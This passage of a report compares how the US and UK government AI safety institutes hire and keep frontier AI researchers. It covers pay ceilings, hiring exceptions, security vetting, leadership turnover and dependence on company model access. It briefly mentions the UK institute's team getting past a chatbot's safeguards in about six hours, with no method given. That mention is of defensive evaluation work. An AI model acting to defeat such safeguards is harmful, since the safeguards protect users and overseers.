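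Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). That may be true, but the department did not say so until Fall was leaving. Its April announcement called him "the next Director", praised his scientific leadership, and did not mention an interim role. In October he became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

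Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director only on June 30, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In early November the post was still vacant, and Raman was running both NIST and the institute.

The institute's technical judgement still mattered during these months. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities and lifted them after about two weeks. Mitchell, in *SCOOP* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's description of the findings, but it shows that the government had people able to do the tests while the leadership changed.

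### Christiano's return to research

Christiano's role had shrunk by the summer. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists him as a technical adviser at the institute, no longer as head of AI safety. On August 4, 2026, he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was again executive director of the Alignment Research Center, after a little over two years in government under two presidents.

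Christiano gave research as his reason for leaving. ARC is trying to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do and to use the explanations to find and correct dangerous behaviour. He put its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at only about 10 percent, but thought the potential benefit made the work an exceptional opportunity. He did not mention pay, the renaming or the turmoil over the director. Because he still advises the government, he has reasons not to complain about it in public, so his silence is weak evidence that these matters played no part. Company pay probably did not draw him away, though, since he went to a nonprofit.

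He planned to spend some of his time advising governments and said he might do more later. He was still a senior technical adviser at the institute when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September. The foundation said he would take no part in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations at the institute. The institute can therefore still consult him, but not on the tests it had hired him to run.

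### Closer to the White House

The institute's staff have meanwhile lost some control over their work. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed a draft guide to evaluating how much AI increases people's abilities, advice on handling incidents during AI training, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. The restriction appears to apply mainly to findings about American companies' models. The freedom to publish helps attract many researchers to public jobs, so even a partial ban weakens what the institute can offer in place of high pay.

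In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the test results or keep them from the public, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money.

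More money would matter, because the institute has not been hiring for some of its most important work. Its Frontier Assessment team designs ways to measure how far AI agents get on hard tasks and what their work costs, and its Partnerships team manages agreements with AI companies. The institute's careers page stated on September 30, 2026 that neither team was hiring (NIST, 2026), so even a frontier researcher willing to work for $197,200 a year would have found no opening on either.

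## How the UK AI Security Institute recruited from AI companies

The UK institute does much the same work as its American counterpart but has far more money. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, has chaired it from the start.

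### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April 2023. By September the taskforce's team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. By the end of October the research team had tripled in size and the combined experience had reached 150 years, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). During the same period, ministers told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

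In February 2024, the institute had 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience and aimed for 50 to 60 people by the end of the year, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported that the team had passed 30 by May. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by 2026. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

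Hogarth called combined years of experience the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure. It is a strange measure because a professor with 15 years in the field who comes in one day a week adds as much to the total as five full-time researchers with three years each. The total also rises without any hiring, since a team of 23 gains nearly two years of experience every month. The progress reports do not define frontier experience, so the total may mix years spent training large models at a company with years in a university group. The number of researchers is a better guide to growth, though it does not measure seniority.

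### Who came from the companies

In its second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce wrote that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and the companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The taskforce wrote that it could compete on mission but not on pay.

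Four people made up the research leadership by May 2024:

| Name | Came from | Joined | Post | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Announced September 2023 | Research director | Left |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | October 2023 | Chief technology officer from May 2024 | Vice-chair |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Announced February 2024 | Research director | No departure announced |
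| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | April 2024 | Research director, then chief scientist | Left, but still advising |

Irving's appointment is the strongest evidence that a government can hire a frontier AI researcher straight from a company. He led a safety team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, and is best known for "debate", a proposed method of supervising very capable AI in which systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might attract some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. He left DeepMind that December, and so, unlike Paul Christiano at the US institute, gave up a current company job. He started at the institute four months later and was not on loan.

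Irving's move may have been easier because Google's shares trade publicly. A researcher leaving DeepMind can sell vested stock at any time, which someone leaving OpenAI or Anthropic often cannot do. The amount of unvested stock Irving gave up is not public.

Leung also came from a company, but she had led OpenAI's governance team, which worked more on rules and safety procedures than on building models. Gal kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford while working for the taskforce. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic and another early recruit, returned to research and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, became a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating".

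The institute does not seem to publish what share of its technical staff have worked at an AI company. Its job adverts mention "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its website refers to people from "industry, academic and nonprofit labs", which could describe almost any mix of backgrounds. In September 2023 the taskforce named five places where its researchers had worked: two companies (DeepMind and Microsoft), two AI safety nonprofits and a university research centre.

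Some recruits could have joined a company but had not yet. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break through AI models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star. People like him are probably easier to hire than people like Irving, because they have no company stock to forfeit.

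### A ceiling of £145,000

The AI Security Institute pays technical staff a base salary on civil service scales plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend without restriction. Its 2025 advert for *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* listed five salary levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the allowance (£76,230) was larger than the base salary (£68,770).

The institute's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of base salary, excluding the allowance. At the top level this comes to about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it covered the whole £145,000. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* listed a top-level base of £76,475 and an allowance of £68,525. The most senior advertised researchers were therefore getting about £2,200 a year more in pension contributions than in 2025, but the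 same total pay. Adverts at the institute's launch three years earlier had offered between £85,000 and £135,000, as The Stack reported at the time.

A salary of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, slightly less than the $197,200 cap on most US government salaries. Britain has therefore not built its larger team by offering higher salaries than the US government.

The ceiling is harder to compare with company pay in London, because the OpenAI and DeepMind adverts that The Stack looked at in 2023 did not disclose salaries. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, but it is unclear how many did or whether the offers were for jobs in Britain. Even so, the pay gap for a senior researcher is clearly very large.

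The adverts say the jobs fall outside the normal pay framework for government digital staff because they need specialised expertise, but they don't explain why salaries stop at £145,000. A likely reason is a Treasury control on senior pay, which from 2018 required a minister to approve most new public appointments at £150,000 or more. The £145,000 ceiling doesn't apply to the institute's senior leaders, so Irving may have earned more.

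The institute could afford to pay a handful of researchers several times the current limit, but the rules don't allow it. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of the institute's £66 million in funding. The institute evidently sees pay as a problem, because in 2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to develop "non-standard reward approaches" and a more competitive offer.

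### Hiring without open competition

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service posts on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, to make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute asked for help with this in 2024, arguing that it had to build a team quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

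The Civil Service Commission responded by giving the institute a "class approval". According to the Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), a department usually needs permission for each exceptional appointment, but a class approval covers several posts before the department has identified anyone to fill them. The Commission at first allowed only a small number of hires in certain kinds of role, and required both technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, it raised the limit on hires and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

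According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical candidates send a CV and a short statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. The Commission wrote that AI companies normally take one week to get a candidate from application to first day. That seems too fast even for a company, and the Commission gives no figure for the institute.

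Exceptional appointments last for a fixed period. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 advert *UX Engineer* offered 12 to 24 months on a fixed-term contract, loan or secondment, and labelled the post "not fair and open", the official term for a job filled without full competition. The 2025 research scientist advert was for a permanent job and included the standard wording on open competition, so the institute seems to use both routes. The Commission publishes individual exceptions only at Pay Band 2, a senior management grade, and above, so outsiders cannot count how many researchers were hired through exceptions.

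These arrangements address the kind of complaint that NIST staff reportedly made about Christiano's appointment. The institute still chooses whom to hire, but an outside regulator sets the conditions in advance and checks whether the institute has met them.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but security vetting is much more restrictive. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can start testing models within months but would normally wait years before seeing highly secret material.

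Some jobs are less open than the careers page suggests. The 2025 research scientist post required the middle level of clearance and willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advert for team leaders, *Workstream Lead- AISI- L6*, offered £125,000 to £135,000. It required clearance, offered no visa sponsorship and was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to Europeans with settled status. Those terms would exclude most Americans working at AI companies. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a programme manager at a US nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, criticised clearance rules that shut out experts without long UK residence, as well as rigid promotion structures.

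### What recruits get instead

The taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The institute now advertises access to several frontier models before their release and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. Staff can publish, work with outside groups and choose research projects without considering products. They can also contact the prime minister's office directly.

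In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that he joined the institute because he thought technical safety research was moving too slowly, coordination between AI companies and the rest of society had too few resources, and governments had a large part to play in that coordination. Within days of arriving, he was helping with the technical details of the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. He has called the role his favourite job so far.

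When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety work and advise on policy, because he thought the best research needed a company's models and scale. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on groupthink inside the companies, whose safety teams he thinks pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He still accepts that some work is easiest inside a company, such as training at full scale or studying the internal workings of the newest models.

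Irving also found that government bureaucracy hindered the institute less over time because good results earned it more freedom. The Commission describes the hiring exceptions similarly. This helps explain why the second 50 researchers may have been easier to recruit than the first ten.

His account is favourable, and he uses it to encourage others to apply. But he had already decided to leave, and the reasons he gives match what the taskforce was promising in 2023. Hogarth gives a similar explanation for his choice. He sold his Anthropic stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion. He told The New York Times that the decision was "expensive" but right. Nobody seems to have asked the people who turned the institute down, who might rank pay and mission differently.

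### Dependence on the companies

Early access to models is one of the institute's main attractions, but it depends on the companies' goodwill because the institute has no regulatory power. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If that happened often, researchers who had left companies to work on the newest models at the institute would have less reason to stay.

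The relationship also raises doubts about the institute's independence. The institute tests products made by its senior staff's former employers and needs those companies' permission to do so. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

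The institute justifies working closely with companies by saying that they act on its findings. Davies said they try to fix the weaknesses his team reports and then come back with the results. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. This record suggests that the companies have not captured the institute. The taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments, along with the civil service rules on jobs people take after leaving. These protections cover individuals' interests but don't limit a company's ability to refuse access.

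### How long they stayed

In his 2026 account, Irving also said he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. By November the careers page listed both him and Gal as former staff. Irving had stayed for a little over two years, about as long as Christiano spent at the US institute and at least as long as the 12 to 24 months advertised in 2024.

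Leung stayed for almost three years. From August 2025 she divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains the institute's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

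The institute does not seem to publish turnover figures, so these few departures are the main public evidence on retention. None of the senior people who left is known to have gone back to an AI company. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, according to the foundation's announcement. Junior researchers might behave differently because they have more to gain from company pay, but their moves are harder to track because no one issues press releases about them.

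Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as the institute's director in 2025, on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over when Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then the government had abolished DSIT, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

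The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Leung, whom it hired under a Conservative government, later advised two Labour prime ministers. This history is unlike what happened to Collin Burns in Washington. A researcher considering leaving a company for the institute can reasonably expect the job to survive an election.

The AI Security Institute may find it harder to replace the people who built its research team than to stay open. In his farewell, Irving invited experienced researchers to take over his job, and in October the institute was still advertising on its job board for research directors.
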